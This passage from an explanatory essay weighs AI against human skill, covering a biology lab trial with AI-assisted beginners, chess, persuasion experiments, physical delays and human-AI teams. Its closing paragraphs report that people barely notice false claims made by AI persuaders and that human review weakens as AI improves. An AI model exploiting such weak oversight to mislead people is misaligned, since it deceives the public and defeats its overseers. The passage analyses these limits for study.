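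Access to AI made no detectable difference to whether people completed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI did seem to help with growing cells. In that task, 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. On another task the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and suggested the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

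So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably help more.

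The trial compared beginners with AI to beginners without it, so it doesn't show whether AI could do laboratory work better than an expert. But it does show that a model's ability may produce little practical success when an inexperienced person has to carry out its instructions. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

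### Why the results differ

| Contest | How soon one learns the result | Physical delay | Starting resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess from an equal start | minutes, over millions of practice games | none | equal | AI wins almost always |
| Chess with a handicap | the same | none | human ahead | depends on the handicap and the time allowed |
| Persuasion by text | minutes, if someone measures opinions | reading and typing | equal access to a willing reader | AI beats experts, but most of the effect fades |
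| Laboratory work by beginners | days or weeks | growing cells and handling equipment | equal laboratories | little clear benefit from 2025 models |

Fast feedback helps AI because AI can practise far more often than a person. A chess program gets a result at the end of every game. The debaters had no measurement of how persuasive they had been until the researchers coached them, and people trying to persuade others in ordinary life rarely get one. But a developer could record the results of millions of conversations and train a model on them. In a laboratory, a beginner may wait several days to learn that a step failed, and an AI advising that beginner gets the result no sooner.

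Physical delays limit how much faster thinking can shorten a project, just as the serial part of a job limits the speedup in Amdahl's law. If six weeks of a ten-week project are spent waiting for cells to grow, even thinking a million times faster makes the project only about 1.7 times as fast. An AI could run many projects at once, but only by using more laboratories.

Starting resources can offset a lead in skill, as in the odds games, but they matter less where AI needs few of them. The arguments of Chollet and of Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about work that depends on slow experiments, expensive equipment or other people's permission than about contests that take place entirely on a computer.

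### When people use AI too

In most real contests people can use AI themselves. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which human players consult engines. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which engine to trust and when. Gwern says that by 2018 such teams played no better than an engine alone.

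Human review of an AI's work can stop being useful as the AI improves. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, and a person reviews them all and corrects half of the 50 mistakes. The review adds 25 correct decisions, but that gain disappears if the person also wrongly changes 25 of the 950 good ones, or 2.6 per cent. If the AI improves to 990 right and the person still corrects half the mistakes, wrongly changing just five good decisions, or 0.5 per cent, is enough to erase the gain. To remain useful, the reviewer has to become more accurate as the AI does, even if the work stays the same.

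Experiments show a similar pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 studies and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

People therefore add most when they know enough to judge the AI's answers and the AI still makes mistakes that they can spot. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the beginners knew too little to recognise the models' mistakes, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In chess, even grandmasters have little left to correct in the AI's play.

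A person may also contribute something other than skill. A fundraiser who sends AI-written messages could match the AI's speed and add the trust of donors who know him. But a rival could do the same, and the contest might then depend on who had the better model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give the companies that build the models great influence, since they could decide which positions their models argue for.

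People can also keep the role Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to have, supervising AI and deciding what it may do. To do that, they need to be able to tell when it is wrong. In the persuasion experiments, whether people thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The participants were members of the public in a short conversation, and a professional reviewer with time and records to check should do better. But a reviewer who has to check 37 claims in 15 minutes has less than 30 seconds for each.
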